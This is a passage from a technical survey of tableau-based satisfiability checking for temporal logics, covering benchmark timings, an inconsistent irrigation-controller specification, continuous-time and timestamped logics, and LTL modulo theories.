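|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing | 5.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Powertrain | 2.3 | 25.0 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Transmission and fuel control | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Satellite attitude control | 3.1 | over 120 | over 120 | 0.02 |
| Aerospace software | 8.8 | over 120 | 37.6 | over 120 |
| Irrigation controller | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 | over 120 |

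The programs that finished agreed on every set, so the flaw had not affected the published verdicts. The repaired tableau times out on the satellite and aerospace sets, as the 2025 program did when its jumps were switched off. This suggests that both sets depend on long jumps, which the new rule permits less often. But on one suite of random STL formulas, the repaired tableau was the fastest of the three engines on 69 per cent of the satisfiable formulas and 55 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones. Together, the three engines solved every set in the table, so the program can run them all at once and take the first answer.

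### An irrigation controller that contradicts itself

The last row of the table is a small specification for watering a field, where f is the flow of water in litres per minute:

- W1 = G[0,100] F[10,40](f ≥ 50). From every step up to 100, the flow reaches 50 at some point between 10 and 40 steps later.
- W2 = G[0,120](f ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30](f < 5)). Within 10 steps of reaching 50, the flow drops below 5 and stays there for 30 more steps.
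- W3 = G[0,120](f < 100). The flow never reaches 100.

Each requirement is reasonable alone, but together they are inconsistent. W1, applied at step 0, requires watering at some step s between 10 and 40. W2 then requires a dry spell that begins at some step u, no more than 10 steps after s, and lasts until u+30. But W1, applied at step u−10, requires watering between u and u+30, during the dry spell. This argument does not use W3, so the core is {W1, W2}.

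The program finds the contradiction in under a second. Its tableau engine builds this core by collecting the conflicting constraints from all the failed branches and tracing them back to the requirements that produced them. This method does not guarantee a minimal core, but this one is minimal.

The conflict would disappear if W2 required a dry spell one step shorter, with G[0,29] in place of G[0,30]. The controller could then satisfy all three requirements by watering at steps 10, 41, 72, 103 and 134 with a flow of 50 and staying dry in between. A version without numbers, such as "water again and again, and always dry out afterwards", would be consistent, so checking it would not reveal the conflict.

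### Time without steps

A discrete check does not cover what happens between steps, when a fast-moving robot might briefly exceed its speed limit. Continuous time has no next step to which a tableau could carry an obligation. In *Unfolding Continuous Time*, Yu, Lee and Bae (2026) instead divide the signal into intervals on which no relevant formula changes its truth value, and pass obligations from one interval to the next. For example, if G[5,6](x ≥ 0) holds throughout the first second, x ≥ 0 must hold from 5 to 7 seconds. That window may span several later intervals, so the tableau uses clocks to track it.

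The method assumes a finite time horizon, finitely many changes of truth value and no deadlines at an exact instant. The size of the tableau is exponential in the length of the formula and in the precision of its time bounds. Yu and colleagues use the method for model checking rather than for checking consistency. They turn the tableau for a negated requirement into an automaton and run it alongside a model of the physical system, in which differential equations describe the motion.

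### Timestamps and arithmetic

Another way to add deadlines is to give every state a timestamp and let formulas compare timestamps, as timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) does. In G x.(request → F y.(deliver ∧ y ≤ x + 5)), the variables x and y record the times of the request and the delivery. In the tree tableau by Geatti and colleagues, each move to the next state creates one child for every possible advance of the clock, up to a limit that is roughly the product of the formula's constants. The LOOP rule accepts a repetition only if time has passed during it. Satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for TPTL, compared with PSPACE-complete for LTL. Adding past operators, which doesn't raise the complexity of LTL, makes the TPTL problem non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. Limiting how far in time each operator can reach brings the complexity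 back to EXPSPACE. These results assume whole-number timestamps. For real-valued time, *Generalizing Non-Punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers* (Krishna, Madnani and colleagues, 2021) recalls that satisfiability for TPTL and MTL with both future and past operators is undecidable in general. A fragment of MTL that forbids deadlines such as "exactly five seconds later" is decidable and EXPSPACE-complete.

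Satisfiability is harder to check when formulas compare values at different steps. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) allows formulas such as G(next(battery) = battery − 1), in which the battery loses one unit at every step except the last. Since the steps now depend on one another, the tableau passes the constraints of a whole branch to the solver together. Satisfiability is undecidable in general, and the tableau is only a semi-decision procedure, which finds a satisfying trace if one exists but may run forever if none does. The version built into BLACK could find a trace that counts from 0 to 2,590 within five minutes. It never stops on G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2), because it keeps postponing F(x < 2). Reynolds's PRUNE rule would stop it, but would also wrongly reject the draining battery with the goal F(battery = 0), since the label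 stays the same while the charge falls.

In *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (2023), Geatti, Gianola and colleagues replace PRUNE with a rule that also takes into account what the earlier steps imply about the current values. This guarantees that the tableau stops for several kinds of formula, including those that never compare values at different steps, such as G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2). The guarantee does not cover a battery that starts at 100, loses one unit per step and must eventually read 101, because each step leaves a charge that the search has not seen before. They had not yet implemented the rule.
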